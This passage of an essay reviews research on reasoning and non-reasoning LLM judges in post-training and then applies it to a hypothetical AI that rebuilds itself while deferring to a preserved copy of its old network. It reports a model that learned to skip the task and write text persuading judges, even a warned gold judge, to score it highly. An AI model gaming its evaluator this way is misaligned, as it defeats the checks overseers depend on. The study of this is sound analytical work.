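In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict with judges that don't. They trained both kinds to imitate gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that served as the gold judge. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed over-optimisation and raised the peak gold score, but every model trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up with high scores from that judge and poor ones from the gold judge. With reasoning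 judges, the gold scores kept rising too.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that this had not solved the problem. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to avoid the task and write text that persuaded the judge to give a high score anyway. The trick worked on the gold judge even after the team rewrote the judge's instructions to warn about it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which preferred the Llama model's creative writing to a baseline system's about 90% of the time.

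This is probably the most worrying result for an AI that plans to keep an exact copy of its old network. The gold judge was fully intact and much larger than the model that fooled it, whereas in a rebuild the successor would be more capable than the old network.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got a different result with short stories. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the judges that answered directly trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges and writers of 4 billion parameters, the writer trained by the direct judge peaked at 961 on a chess-style rating scale, while the one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and later fell to 501.

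The way the judges learned to reason may explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues' successful judges copied the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its verdicts. When the team rewarded judges only for correct verdicts, as Raychev and colleagues did, over-optimisation returned. Yet for judges with 4 billion parameters, dropping the reasoning lowered agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test only from 85.9 to 85.1 out of 100. An AI that checked an imitation of its old network on familiar cases could easily miss a difference like this.

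The story results call for caution because the two kinds of judge were trained differently, another network defined good writing, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues did find that making the judge larger still helped when it was already bigger than the writer. A successor that defers to its old network would be in the opposite position, because its judge would stay the same size while its planner improved.

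### Explicit but unreadable

A specification that points to the old network can be exact, yet someone who reads all of it still can't tell what the successor's values are. "Act only if the network in this file outputs 'yes' for this description" is a formal condition, and an engineer might well prove that a successor always meets it. But the proof would hold whatever the file contained. Rivals who needed to read the successor's values before trusting a promise would learn nothing useful.

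A goal that defers to the old network gives up transparency to preserve fidelity. For many purposes this may be a good trade. A preserved network gives Omohundro's AI the fixed standard it needs, without the risk of leaving out a value. But the copy preserves a way of responding to questions, and a planner that searches hard enough will find questions the old network answers badly. Deferral is safest when the successor considers a modest number of plans, or when it uses the old network mainly to veto them. Both precautions limit what the successor can do, so deferral reduces capability as well as transparency.

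The AI could also use the pointer temporarily, deferring to the old network while it drafts and tests a readable specification. It would still have to extract its values, but it would have more time, and early mistakes would do less harm.
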